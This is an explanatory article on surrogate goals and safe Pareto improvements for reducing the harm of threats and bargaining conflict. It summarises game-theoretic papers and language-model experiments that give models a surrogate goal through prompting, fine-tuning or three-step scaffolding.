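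Suppose that T is 50 and Alice's costs for the two attacks vary independently. In Baumann's example, both costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and only Alice knows their exact values. Bob can choose how much less the surrogate attack costs Alice on average.

| Average saving to Alice from attacking the surrogate | Chance that she prefers it | Bob's bargaining loss | Bob's net gain if p = 50% | Bob's net gain if p = 2% |
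|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 12.2 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 18.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | 22.0 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | 23.1 | −0.52 |

If Alice is likely to carry out her threat, Bob should make the surrogate much easier for her to attack than he is. If she almost never carries out threats, he should make it only slightly easier to attack, or no easier, and accept that about half of her threats will still be aimed at him. Baumann concludes that Bob can't have both a high chance of deflecting threats and a negligible bargaining loss. Baumann thinks that for some values, adopting a surrogate may not be worthwhile. The surrogate works best when T is very large, as it is for the threats that worry advocates of a single controller.

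Alice may also be unsure about Bob. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019), she estimates how vulnerable each goal is to threats, which depends on how much the target cares and how costly the threat would be. She probably knows more about the original goal, because nearly everyone wants to stay alive and few people mind platinum spheres. If she cares only about the average, the surrogate just has to look slightly more vulnerable on average. But if picking a target that turned out to be invulnerable would be very bad for her, she will want a larger margin.

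In one of Baumann's examples, the threatener's payoff from threatening a goal with vulnerability x is 1 − 1/x, which falls steeply as x approaches zero and hardly rises once x is large. Suppose she knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, but her estimate of the surrogate's is lognormal, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the surrogate's expected vulnerability has to be 28% higher than the original's before she prefers it. If the standard deviation is 1, it has to be 2.7 times as high. A threatener who likes risk might choose the surrogate even if its expected vulnerability were slightly lower. Baumann says it is unclear whether real threateners have preferences that would make the trade-off severe.

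Alice could also threaten both goals at once. Making Bob care more about the surrogate doesn't prevent this, since Alice may want to make the biggest threat she can. Baumann therefore prefers surrogates that can be threatened on any scale, so that Alice can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere, or to burn $200 instead of $100, without also threatening Bob's life. The two goals should also be separate. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder in general, Alice could attack both goals by killing Bob.

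Even a well-chosen surrogate can become easier or harder to threaten than the original goal. New mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap, or other industries might use up all the platinum. Making a sphere is also legal, whereas threatening to kill someone is not, so the surrogate might attract people who would never have dared to make a death threat. Baumann suggests a rule that assigns a different surrogate to each situation, always about as easy to threaten as the original goal. Burning money comes close to such a rule because burning $100 costs Alice the same as spending $100 on adverts. But the adverts might also get her sued, and the agent would have to account for that risk.

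### Whether Alice can believe it

Bob could pretend to have a surrogate goal. If Alice believed him and threatened it, his agent could refuse every time and Bob would lose nothing he cares about, so she has good reason to be suspicious. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent will ignore any threat to the surrogate. She will prefer to threaten the surrogate only if the agent gives in at least 56% of the time when its concern is genuine, compared with 50% for threats against Bob himself. If she thinks the chance is 40%, the agent must give in at least 83% of the time. If she thinks it is more than 50%, she will threaten Bob himself, even if an agent with genuine concern would always give in.

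In that case, according to Baumann, Bob is no worse off than if he had never adopted the surrogate, because the agent still responds to real threats as it did before. This is true if it does and if Alice would have made the threat anyway.

The agent will find it hard to remove her doubt through its behavior. People show that they want to stay alive by avoiding danger, often giving up other things to do so. An agent with an ideal surrogate goal gives no such evidence, since Bob doesn't want it to waste money on the surrogate when nobody is threatening him. Baumann sees a direct conflict between making the surrogate credible and not spending on it, if others learn what an agent values mainly by watching it. The agent could spend some money on the surrogate to prove that it cares, but Bob would bear the cost. AI systems might avoid this problem if others could inspect their goals or run accurate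 simulations of them.

The agent also has a reason to keep a genuine surrogate secret, because Alice can't threaten something she doesn't know it cares about. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it.

### Keeping the agent's behaviour the same

Once Alice has switched to the surrogate, Bob loses 10 if he pays her and nothing if he refuses, so he would now like his agent to refuse every time. If Alice foresees this, she will not switch. If Bob has meanwhile told his agent to refuse all threats, and Alice goes back to threatening him, he loses 50 whenever she follows through.

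A defender of surrogates can reply that Bob should commit to leaving the agent's policy unchanged. The agent would work out how it would have responded if Alice could only have threatened Bob himself, and respond to the surrogate threat in the same way. Alice should accept the surrogate only if the agent is bound to do this. A promise to treat both threats alike isn't enough, since an agent that refuses all threats also keeps that promise.

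The promise Alice needs may be hard to make. If surrogates became common, people might not know how agents would have bargained without them. Bob might break the promise without meaning to, for instance by switching to a tougher agent years later because toughness no longer seems to harm him. Even if nobody deliberately chose tougher agents, companies whose agents happened to refuse more often would keep more money and grow faster. If threateners couldn't tell the tougher agents from the rest, they would trust everyone's surrogates less.

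If threateners could tell reliable agents from unreliable ones, a company with a reliable agent might still face only harmless threats, while its competitors faced real ones. The promise is also easier to keep when the surrogate covers a single dispute, or when the agent makes all later decisions. In a single dispute, Bob could use a human negotiator and sign a contract that cuts the negotiator's fee if Alice burns money, just as it would if Alice did real damage. He might beg the negotiator never to give in, but she would have a financial reason to ignore him.

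The agent could also care too much about the surrogate. If it hates to see money burn, it might pay for fire safety in other people's banks, or lobby for a ban on burning banknotes. A ban would make it riskier for Alice to burn her money, so she might go back to the adverts. Baumann suggests choosing something so rare that it almost never comes up outside a threat, which is why his sphere has such an exact diameter. Better still, the agent could object to burning money only when a threatener does it. But it would then have to tell threats from offers of trade, which can be very hard.

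Yudkowsky objects that an agent with a surrogate goal would have a reason to change its goals again. Once it dreads platinum spheres, it has the same reason to protect itself from threats about spheres as it had for threats against Bob. It could adopt a second surrogate for the first, or delete the first. Baumann thinks the agent could avoid this by also wanting to keep its present goals. He admits that it isn't clear how to arrange this, since an agent that could never change its goals might miss other good reasons to change them. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals. If the best policy is to treat threats about spheres as if they mattered, it will do that while caring only about what it cared about before.

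Baumann also considers surrogate goals whose violation would benefit the target. Bob's agent might treat a large donation to Bob's favourite charity as a disaster, so Alice would have to make that donation to carry out her threat. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle. The agent would have to avoid obstructing ordinary donations, and Bob would have an even stronger reason to hope that it refuses Alice's demand.

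### Surrogates among many agents

In a multipolar future, one threat may pressure several targets. If Alice threatens to kill Bob, his relatives may pay her too. If Bob and his relatives each adopt a different surrogate, she has to threaten each of them separately, and may find it easier to threaten Bob's life instead. Baumann notes that sharing one surrogate is not always better. Suppose Bob and Carol have only a few interests in common, but both give their agents the surrogate of preventing money from being burned. A threatener who wants only Carol's resources may then get a payment from Bob as well.

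Ideally, the more similar two people's goals are, the more similar their surrogates would be. Baumann describes this as a mapping from original goals to surrogates that preserves the distances between them. But the choice of surrogate is almost arbitrary, so it is hard to see how agents who can't communicate would settle on the same mapping. Some might also gain by departing from it. An agent with an unusual surrogate might attract fewer threats, while an agent who shares a surrogate with many powerful agents might benefit if they joined together to ban threats against it. Baumann thinks that nobody yet understands threats among many agents well enough to predict the outcome.

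### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats, without otherwise changing the models' behavior.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked each by hand in two rounds and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a company with a reputation for fraud threatens to spread damaging rumours about David, a restaurant owner, unless he buys a listing in its directory. Spreading the rumours would cost the company a certain sum. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

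At first, some models never gave in to any threat, so they had a surrogate goal only in a trivial sense. Many others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to weigh pros and cons, ignore threats that would not harm the user, and give in to highly effective ones. They then sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

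They compared four methods of adding the surrogate goal.

- **Prompting.** A single prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat the burning of a threatener's money like an equally expensive attack on the user.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it responds to real ones, and to keep ignoring pointless threats. The training used 69 of the scenarios, leaving 32 for testing.
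- **Three-step scaffolding.** A program first asks the model whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the program asks for a version in which an ordinary threat of the same cost replaces the surrogate one. It then asks for a decision on that version.
- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator.** This uses the same three steps, but a model trained on 71 of the scenarios does the rewriting.

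Each of the three steps takes place in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the decision never learns that it is dealing with a surrogate. This directly addresses the worry that an agent will become bolder when it knows that nothing real is at stake. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model has to respond as it would to a real threat.

The experiments covered several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 and took place in April 2024. These models are now old, so the results may be weak evidence of how well the methods would work on newer ones.

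The main measure was the difference between how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with the method in place and how often it gave in to the original threat without it. The researchers squared this difference and averaged it over the scenarios. A true average of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. With only 20 samples, chance alone can create a much bigger gap. If a model gives in half the time to both threats, the squared difference between the two observed rates will still average 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, so some results were slightly negative.

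Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. This ranking held for all the models. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Training GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than training it on responses from GPT-4, although GPT-4 is the stronger model.

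Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed how models responded to real threats, and did not generally make models more likely to give in to pointless ones. The simple prompt did change how models responded to real threats, and its effect on pointless threats varied by model.

The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios to test whether the models would pursue the surrogate goal when nobody was threatening anyone. In each scenario, someone's money might burn, by accident in 950 and on purpose in 266. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the chance that a model would act to save the money.

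| Method | Match with response to real threats | Change when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 points if the model reasons first, over 10 if it doesn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |

The simple prompt could also damage performance on unrelated tasks. The researchers tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness with standard benchmarks. With the prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of the capability tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with about 2,200 statements about topics such as seeking power or cooperating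 with other AIs. The models often refused to answer, so the researchers compared only the 197 statements that every combination of model and method had validly answered. None of the methods changed those answers much, but the simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse far more often. The researchers favour the three-step method overall because it has smaller side effects.

A close match on average may not be close enough to deflect a threat. In the running example, if the agent pays 50% of the time when Alice threatens Bob and 47% when she threatens the surrogate, she expects 4.5 from the first threat and 4.17 from the second. She will therefore threaten Bob, although the gap is only 3 percentage points. She would choose the surrogate if the gap were reversed, but the squared difference doesn't show its direction. Bob would need to give Alice an incentive to threaten the surrogate that is bigger than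 the likely error, or make his agent less willing to give in to real threats, which the researchers say their methods could easily be adapted to do.

The experiments also can't show whether an opponent would believe that the agent has a surrogate goal. The threatener in each scenario is a character in a text, and the text fixes which threat she makes. A real Alice would choose between the threats, and would want proof that Bob's agent will run the translation step when she makes her threat. She might find a short program easier to check than the inner workings of a fine-tuned model, but she would also have to know that Bob couldn't switch it off.

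Real disputes also offer more choices than giving in or refusing. Bob could answer an attack on his business with adverts of his own, but the equivalent response to someone burning money isn't obvious. A real threat might also draw in a third party who would ignore a surrogate one. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

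## Safe Pareto improvements: cheaper conflict with the same bargaining positions

A surrogate goal makes an executed threat less harmful to Bob without changing what Alice can expect to gain from him. Oesterheld later developed the idea into a formal theory, which CLR describes as more general. The theory is about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained otherwise. Surrogate goals are a special case of SPIs, which can also help when nobody has made a threat and two sides insist on incompatible demands.

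An ordinary settlement is not safe in this sense. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. The table lists Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Both want to avoid a crash. But suppose each plans to dare and is 95% sure the other will swerve. Each then expects 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 = 4.3, so a settlement that suits both must be worth at least 8.6 in total, but no outcome here is worth more than 6. They can't both be right, but each thinks the other is mistaken.

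Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, mention two other reasons why such players may fail to settle. The players may have no idea how the game would go, because it has several equilibria and it is unclear which, if any, they would reach. Also, even if Alice privately expects to back down, she has an incentive to claim that she will dare, to strengthen her case for a better settlement.

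### Altered instructions

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for improvements that don't require anyone to predict the outcome. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an empty desert where geologists have found oil. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it.

| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
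|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So both will arm, which leaves only the four outcomes in the upper left. If both also demand the desert, they fight a war and each loses 3.

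Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Normally it would tell the commission to do whatever is best for the country. But it doesn't know what the commission will do, and even two brilliant commissions might lead their countries into war.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose different instructions. Each parliament forbids its commission to raise an army and tells it to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. The parliament might enforce this by cutting the commission's pay after such a clash by as much as it would after a real war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one, since otherwise one country could arm and invade its unarmed neighbour.

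| What the commissions do | Payoffs they act on | Real payoffs with the old instructions | Real payoffs with the new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice with the same payoffs, so they should decide as they would have before. If they would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. Nothing changes in the other three cases. A parliament that was certain of winning the desert can therefore accept the new instructions as readily as one that feared a war.

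The game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each side demands the desert a quarter of the time. If both countries play it, war breaks out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the case for these instructions doesn't depend on that assumption.

It does depend on two assumptions.

- **Dominated actions don't matter.** An action is dominated if some other action is better for the player whatever everyone else does. Agents never choose dominated actions, and would play the same way if those actions weren't available. Removing one may make another dominated, so the process continues until none is left.
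- **Agents play games of the same structure in the same way.** Two games have the same structure if one can match up their actions so that each player's payoff v in one game becomes mv + b in the other, where m is positive. The numbers m and b can differ between players.

The second assumption treats payoffs as convertible between scales, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Converting a player's payoffs in this way doesn't change which gambles she prefers.

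Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions, as with a surrogate goal. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, Alice and Bob each own a robot, and the robots must choose between two projects and share a resource that Bob's robot guards. Alice's robot does best by trying to steal the resource, so Bob's robot guards it tightly, which makes both robots less efficient. Alice can tell her robot never to steal, but to choose between the projects as if it were still stealing. Bob's robot can then relax its guard. It is still unclear which projects the robots will choose, but every combination is now better for both owners. For example, payoffs of 2 and 4 become 3 and 5.

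### Playing a token game instead

In the desert example, the commissions have to treat a harmless clash as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, object that the other side may need to see deep into a representative's reasoning to believe that it will do so. That may be impossible when the people deciding have a stake in the result. They therefore study commitments that others can check afterwards from the players' actions alone. Courts or the players' concern for their reputations could enforce such commitments.

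One way to use them is a token game. Alice and Bob first agree what they will really do for each pair of answers. Then each writes an action on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over at the same moment. Writing "dare" affects what happens only through their agreement.

The 2026 paper applies this to Chicken with Concede, which is the Chicken game above with a third action for Bob. He can concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0. Bob would always rather swerve, so he never concedes by default. But conceding gives the two of them 8 in total, more than any other outcome, and Alice could use some of her 8 to compensate him.

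| What the papers say | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What Alice and Bob then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with 5 chances in 12 of a crash; otherwise both swerve |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 |

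The token game replaces every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5, so it has the same structure as the original. If Bob swerves, Alice gains 2 by daring in the original game and 1 in the token game. If he dares, she loses 10 by daring in the original and 5 in the token game. In both games she should dare only if she thinks the chance that Bob will dare is less than one in six.

If a player would have received v in the original game, the token game adds (5 − v)/2. The added amount is never negative, because neither player could have received more than 5. The two overconfident players each expected 4.3 from the original game and now expect 4.65, so they can both accept the token game without agreeing on who would have won. If they both dare as planned, they each get −2 instead of −9.

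The players draw lots for a crash because, if they got 4 each whenever both dared, daring would be better than swerving whatever the other did. Both would dare, and the token game would amount to a fixed settlement of 4 each, which they would reject because each expects 4.3. The threat of a crash therefore has to stay in proportion to the other outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it a strength of SPIs that they can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agents to agree on what is fair. In this example, however, some real crashes remain.

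Token games can work without payments too. In an example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default they contest only the unclaimed part. One country gets 5 and the other 0 if only one sends its navy, they get 2 each if they share it, and −10 each if their navies clash. Controlling the entire seaway would be worth 8 to one country and −1 to the other. In the token game, the country that would have won the unclaimed part gets the entire seaway with probability two-thirds, and its rival gets it otherwise. On average this gives them 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 0. Each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 each for a naval clash in the token game, apparently a slip for −4, which a fair coin toss between sharing and fighting would produce.)

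They also consider players who can prove what they would have done by default. Such players could agree to share whenever both would have dared, and to leave every other outcome unchanged. An SPI of this kind exists whenever at least one default outcome is wasteful. However, few people could prove what they would have done in a fight that never happened.

### When an SPI exists

Some games allow only a fixed settlement that is at least as good for everyone as every default outcome. Default outcomes are those that remain after removing dominated actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players would defect by default, so an agreement to cooperate is safe. Cases are harder when each player could do better by winning than under any available settlement. The table shows when a token game can help in such cases. An outcome is efficient if no lottery over the full game's outcomes would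 make one player better off without making another worse off.

| What the players can do | When an SPI exists |
|---|---|
| Choose lotteries over outcomes (two players) | Always if no default outcome is efficient; sometimes if exactly one pair of payoffs is efficient; never if two or more are |
| Also burn money (two players) | If no default outcome is efficient, or if exactly one pair of payoffs is and it includes the best default payoff of a player who could also get less |
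| Also pay each other | If no default outcome reaches the highest total in the full game, or if some player gets the same payoff in all those that do, this is her best or worst default payoff, and she has at least one other |
| Also sell a bet to an outsider | Unless every default outcome already reaches the highest total, provided that someone will pay for the bet |

The limits in the first two rows follow from the formula mv + b. An efficient outcome must keep its payoffs, since any gain for Alice would be a loss for Bob. If the formula leaves two different payoffs of Alice's unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged, because only one straight line passes through two points. In Chicken without the option to concede, three different outcomes are efficient, so no lottery can provide an SPI.

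Burning money can make an SPI possible where lotteries alone could not, but only one player gains from such an SPI. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, the SPI has to raise Alice's payoff from 4 to 5 in a certain outcome and leave Bob's at 0, so that his incentives don't change. The best they can do is play an outcome worth 5 to each of them and then have Bob burn his 5.

Payments can help even when no action is dominated. Suppose Alice would get 6 instead of 5 by winning at Chicken, while everything else stays as in the first table. The two players' payoffs now sum to 7 when she wins and to less in every other outcome. A token game can use the difference to turn each of her payoffs v into 0.8v + 1.2 while leaving Bob's unchanged. She then gets 2 instead of 1 when Bob wins, 3.6 instead of 3 when both swerve, and −6 instead of −9 when both dare.

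In the original Chicken, payments between the players don't help because all the outcomes except the crash are worth 6 in total, and neither player gets the same payoff in all of them. Alice and Bob could instead promise never to crash and sell a bet that pays 24 if both papers say "dare". In that case, they play some other outcome worth 6 and divide the cost of the bet so that each ends up with −9. A buyer who thinks each of them dares one time in six will pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, which Alice and Bob share and keep whatever happens. If the buyer is right about the odds and pays the full 0.67, their average total rises from 5.33 to 6, the same as if they never fought.

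The sale must not influence how the players act. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore require that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the buyer can't affect what the players do, and that the players learn nothing from the price. A third party could hold the money until the game is over. Two separate pairs of players facing similar games could also swap their bets, and then nobody would have to estimate probabilities.

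Extortion is a hard case for token games. In the running example, Alice can make a binding threat or leave Bob alone, and he can be someone who pays or someone who refuses. Their payoffs add up to 0 both when she leaves him alone and when he pays. No outcome has a higher total, so lotteries, burning money and payments all fail to produce an SPI. An outside buyer could help. If Bob refused, Alice would pay the buyer 1 and Bob would pay 50, the same amounts they would have lost if she had punished him, and she would not harm him. Bob would still lose as much as before, and he would have to be able to afford the payment. If Alice had threatened to create suffering on a vast scale, he might not own anything whose loss would be equally bad for him.

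Altered instructions, such as a surrogate goal, can spare Bob the loss of 50 because they let the agents act on payoffs that differ from the real ones. The choice is therefore between schemes that are easier to verify and schemes that spare the target more.

Requiring safety can also mean giving up gains. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the default outcomes have payoffs (−5, −5), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), and another outcome, never reached by default, has payoffs (3, 3). Suppose (4, 0) and (0, 4) each happen half the time. Each player then averages 2, and both would gain by agreeing on (3, 3). But no SPI that uses only lotteries could help them, because neither (4, 0) nor (0, 4) can be improved for one player without hurting the other. If the players could pay each other, they could always play (3, 3) and then use payments to give each player exactly 1 more than by default.

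### How often random games allow one

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods on 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1. In each game they looked for the SPI with the largest gain in the players' total payoff, treating all default outcomes as equally likely. The averages below count a game without an SPI as a gain of zero.

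| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which both can gain | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settlement | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Fixed settlement with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Altered instructions | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Altered instructions with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
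| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments help far more often than the rest, and by far more. If players also avoid actions that are worse than some random mixture of other actions, the share of games with such an SPI rises from 46% to 52%. The tests exclude outside buyers because the theory already implies that SPIs using them exist in nearly every game.

But in 33% of all games, a token game with payments can benefit only one player. If we count only the games where both can gain, its lead over altered instructions with payments shrinks to about one percentage point. The player who gains nothing might want a share, and giving them one can make the arrangement unsafe. In the version of Chicken where Alice can win 6, paying Bob a fee of 0.1 in every case would leave her with 5.9 after winning. She might still accept, but only if she wasn't too sure of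 winning.

When both players can gain from an SPI, they may want different ones. This happens in about 63% of the games where a token game with payments can benefit both players, but in only about 3% of the games where altered instructions without payments can benefit both. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a player can accept whichever SPI the other demands. She won't lose, and in many bargaining problems she will gain, because any good SPI removes the worst conflict.

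Random games may also be a poor guide to the disputes that matter most. When payoffs are random, two outcomes almost never have exactly the same total. But when two sides fight over a fixed amount of something, every peaceful division may have the same total, as in the desert, the original Chicken and the extortion example. Such ties can rule out an SPI based on payments, so the 46% figure probably overstates how useful this method is for these disputes.

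### Will they play the new game like the old one?

An SPI is safe only if agents play both games in the same way. To show that agents could do this consistently, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine giving each agent a book with one page for every possible game structure. The agent removes the dominated actions, finds the page that matches what is left and follows its advice. Two games with the same structure lead to the same page, so the agent plays them alike. This proves that agents can both avoid dominated actions and play games with the same structure alike, but not that real agents do.

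Real agents may care about features of a game that aren't included in its payoffs. For example, people often coordinate on an option that stands out because of its name or the setting. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that anything relevant to the decision should count as part of the game, so the assumption would not apply to two games that differ in such features. They also note that people admire the winner of Chicken for taking a grave risk, and might admire her less if the players had arranged a safer contest.

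Ideas of fairness cause a similar problem. In the version of Chicken where Alice can win 6, both players originally get 3 if they swerve, and they might choose that outcome because the split is equal. If both swerve in the token game, Alice gets 3.6 and Bob gets 3. The theory treats the two games as having the same structure because it lets each player's payoffs change by a different formula, but Bob may find the new split unfair and dare instead. The token game for Chicken with Concede avoids this problem because it changes both players' payoffs by the same formula.

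The assumption about dominated actions can fail when agents can make commitments. Once Bob has refused to pay, punishing him is a dominated action for Alice, but she will do it anyway if she has committed to it. The game therefore has to include her decision to commit as a move. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the representatives can't make further commitments and don't play the game repeatedly.

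*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) allows other assumptions in place of these two. It imagines someone, perhaps a friend of both players, who chooses which game Alice and Bob will play. She has beliefs such as "if they would swerve in this game, they would also swerve in that one", and combines them to work out whether one game is sure to turn out better than another. For arbitrary beliefs of this kind, no known method is quick in every case. For the two usual assumptions and some natural additions, combining the beliefs step by step efficiently finds every improvement that those assumptions imply.

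One of the additions covers games that are similar but not identical. Suppose two players each choose between a risky action and a cautious one, and both would do best if both took the risk. If a second game makes the risky action more attractive to both, anyone who would take the risk in the first game should also take it in the second. Someone who would be cautious in the first game might do either in the second. This conclusion is weaker than an exact match, but it is easier to believe when the second game isn't a perfect copy of the first.

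A safe Pareto improvement also has to work for agents who know why someone introduced the new game. Alice may see that she now loses only 2 in a crash and decide to be bolder. In a token game this would be a mistake, because she also gains less from daring, and daring is worthwhile at the same odds as before. She can avoid the mistake without forgetting why the token game exists or pretending that its payoffs are different.

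If the players do make that mistake, the token game may still be worth having. If each dares independently with probability q, each averages 3 − 12q² in the original Chicken and 4 − 6q² in the token game. At q = 1/6, these averages are 2.67 and 3.83. The players would have to dare more than 47% of the time in the token game to average less than 2.67. However, the improvement would no longer be safe. If Alice would have swerved and let Bob win, but now dares because a crash seems less terrible, the payoffs fall from 1 for her and 5 for Bob to −2 each.

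The problem is worse with altered instructions, because the agents have to act as if a harmless clash were terrible. Suppose both commissions would have yielded the desert in the original game, giving each country 1. If Aliceland's commission remembers that no war can happen and demands the desert, Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0, so Bobbesia would have done better to keep the old instructions. Still, a close match doesn't seem to require keeping the agent uninformed. In the language-model experiments on surrogate goals, fine-tuning gave the best match, even though nothing hid the surrogate threat from the fine-tuned models.

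Alice's eagerness to play a token game could also make Bob more willing to dare. A player who is certain to win 5 gains nothing from a token game, so if Alice presses for one, Bob may conclude that she has doubts. They could avoid this by agreeing, before any particular dispute arises, to use token games, since neither would yet know who will have the stronger position.

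## When agents would agree to a safe Pareto improvement

An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off as before if they bargain as they would have without it. But people who expect protection from the worst outcome may bargain differently, and each side has to decide whether to take part before it can be sure what the other will do. Both sides may therefore turn down an SPI that would have benefited them.

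### Why each side might refuse

In its SPI agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes three risks that could deter an agent from agreeing to an SPI. One is that a counterpart who also agrees will bargain harder as a result. Suppose Alice and Bob use AI agents to divide a resource worth 100 to either of them. If their demands total more than 100, they fight and both get nothing. Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's agent would demand 40 and a 25% chance that it would demand 50. Demanding 50 would get her 50 for certain, while demanding 60 would get her only 45 on average, so she demands 50.

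Now they adopt an SPI that replaces the fight with a milder contest, which leaves each of them with 30. This can't hurt either of them if their demands stay the same. But demanding 60 is now worth 52.5 to Alice, so she raises her demand. Bob then gets 40 if his agent settles and 30 if it doesn't, an average of 37.5 instead of the 50 he would have had without the SPI. Together they average 90 instead of 100, because they now have a conflict a quarter of the time instead of never. Insurers face a similar problem, which economists call moral hazard, when insured people take less care.

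Bob can protect himself by taking part only if Alice demands no more from him than she would have if he had declined. This condition doesn't protect a willing agent from a counterpart who declines the SPI and bargains harder. Suppose instead that Alice is willing to use SPIs and Bob isn't. He thinks that agents in general hold out for half 25% of the time, so he would normally demand 50. But he suspects that agents who like SPIs are softer and hold out only 10% of the time. Demanding 60 from Alice is then worth 54 to him on average. She gets 40 if her agent settles and nothing if it holds out, and she can't punish him by withdrawing an SPI he has already turned down.

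The remaining risk is that both sides want an SPI but insist on different ones. Suppose Alice and Bob are about to fight over a territory worth 100. Each would lose 50 in the war, whoever won, and each thinks they have a 70% chance of winning, so each expects to gain 20. Each proposes a lottery for the territory instead, with a 70% chance for themselves. Bob would get 30 on average from Alice's lottery, which is better than war. But if he holds out for his own lottery, he can expect 70 if she gives way and 20 if she doesn't, so he should hold out if he thinks she is more than 20% likely to give way. If she thinks the same about him, they go to war, although each would have preferred the other's lottery.

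Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They suggest that a player could accept whichever SPI the other demands. This would prevent the war, but a player known to do this can expect to be offered the worse lottery every time.

### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) looks for conditions under which self-interested agents would agree to a safe Pareto improvement. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Submitting a program is therefore a conditional commitment. Countries might do something similar by passing climate bills whose terms depend on those of other countries' bills.

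Agents that can read each other's programs may still end up in conflict. In one example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting between their owners. The table lists Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob's assistant picks slot 1 | Bob's assistant picks slot 2 | Bob's assistant picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's assistant picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice's assistant picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
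| **Alice's assistant picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

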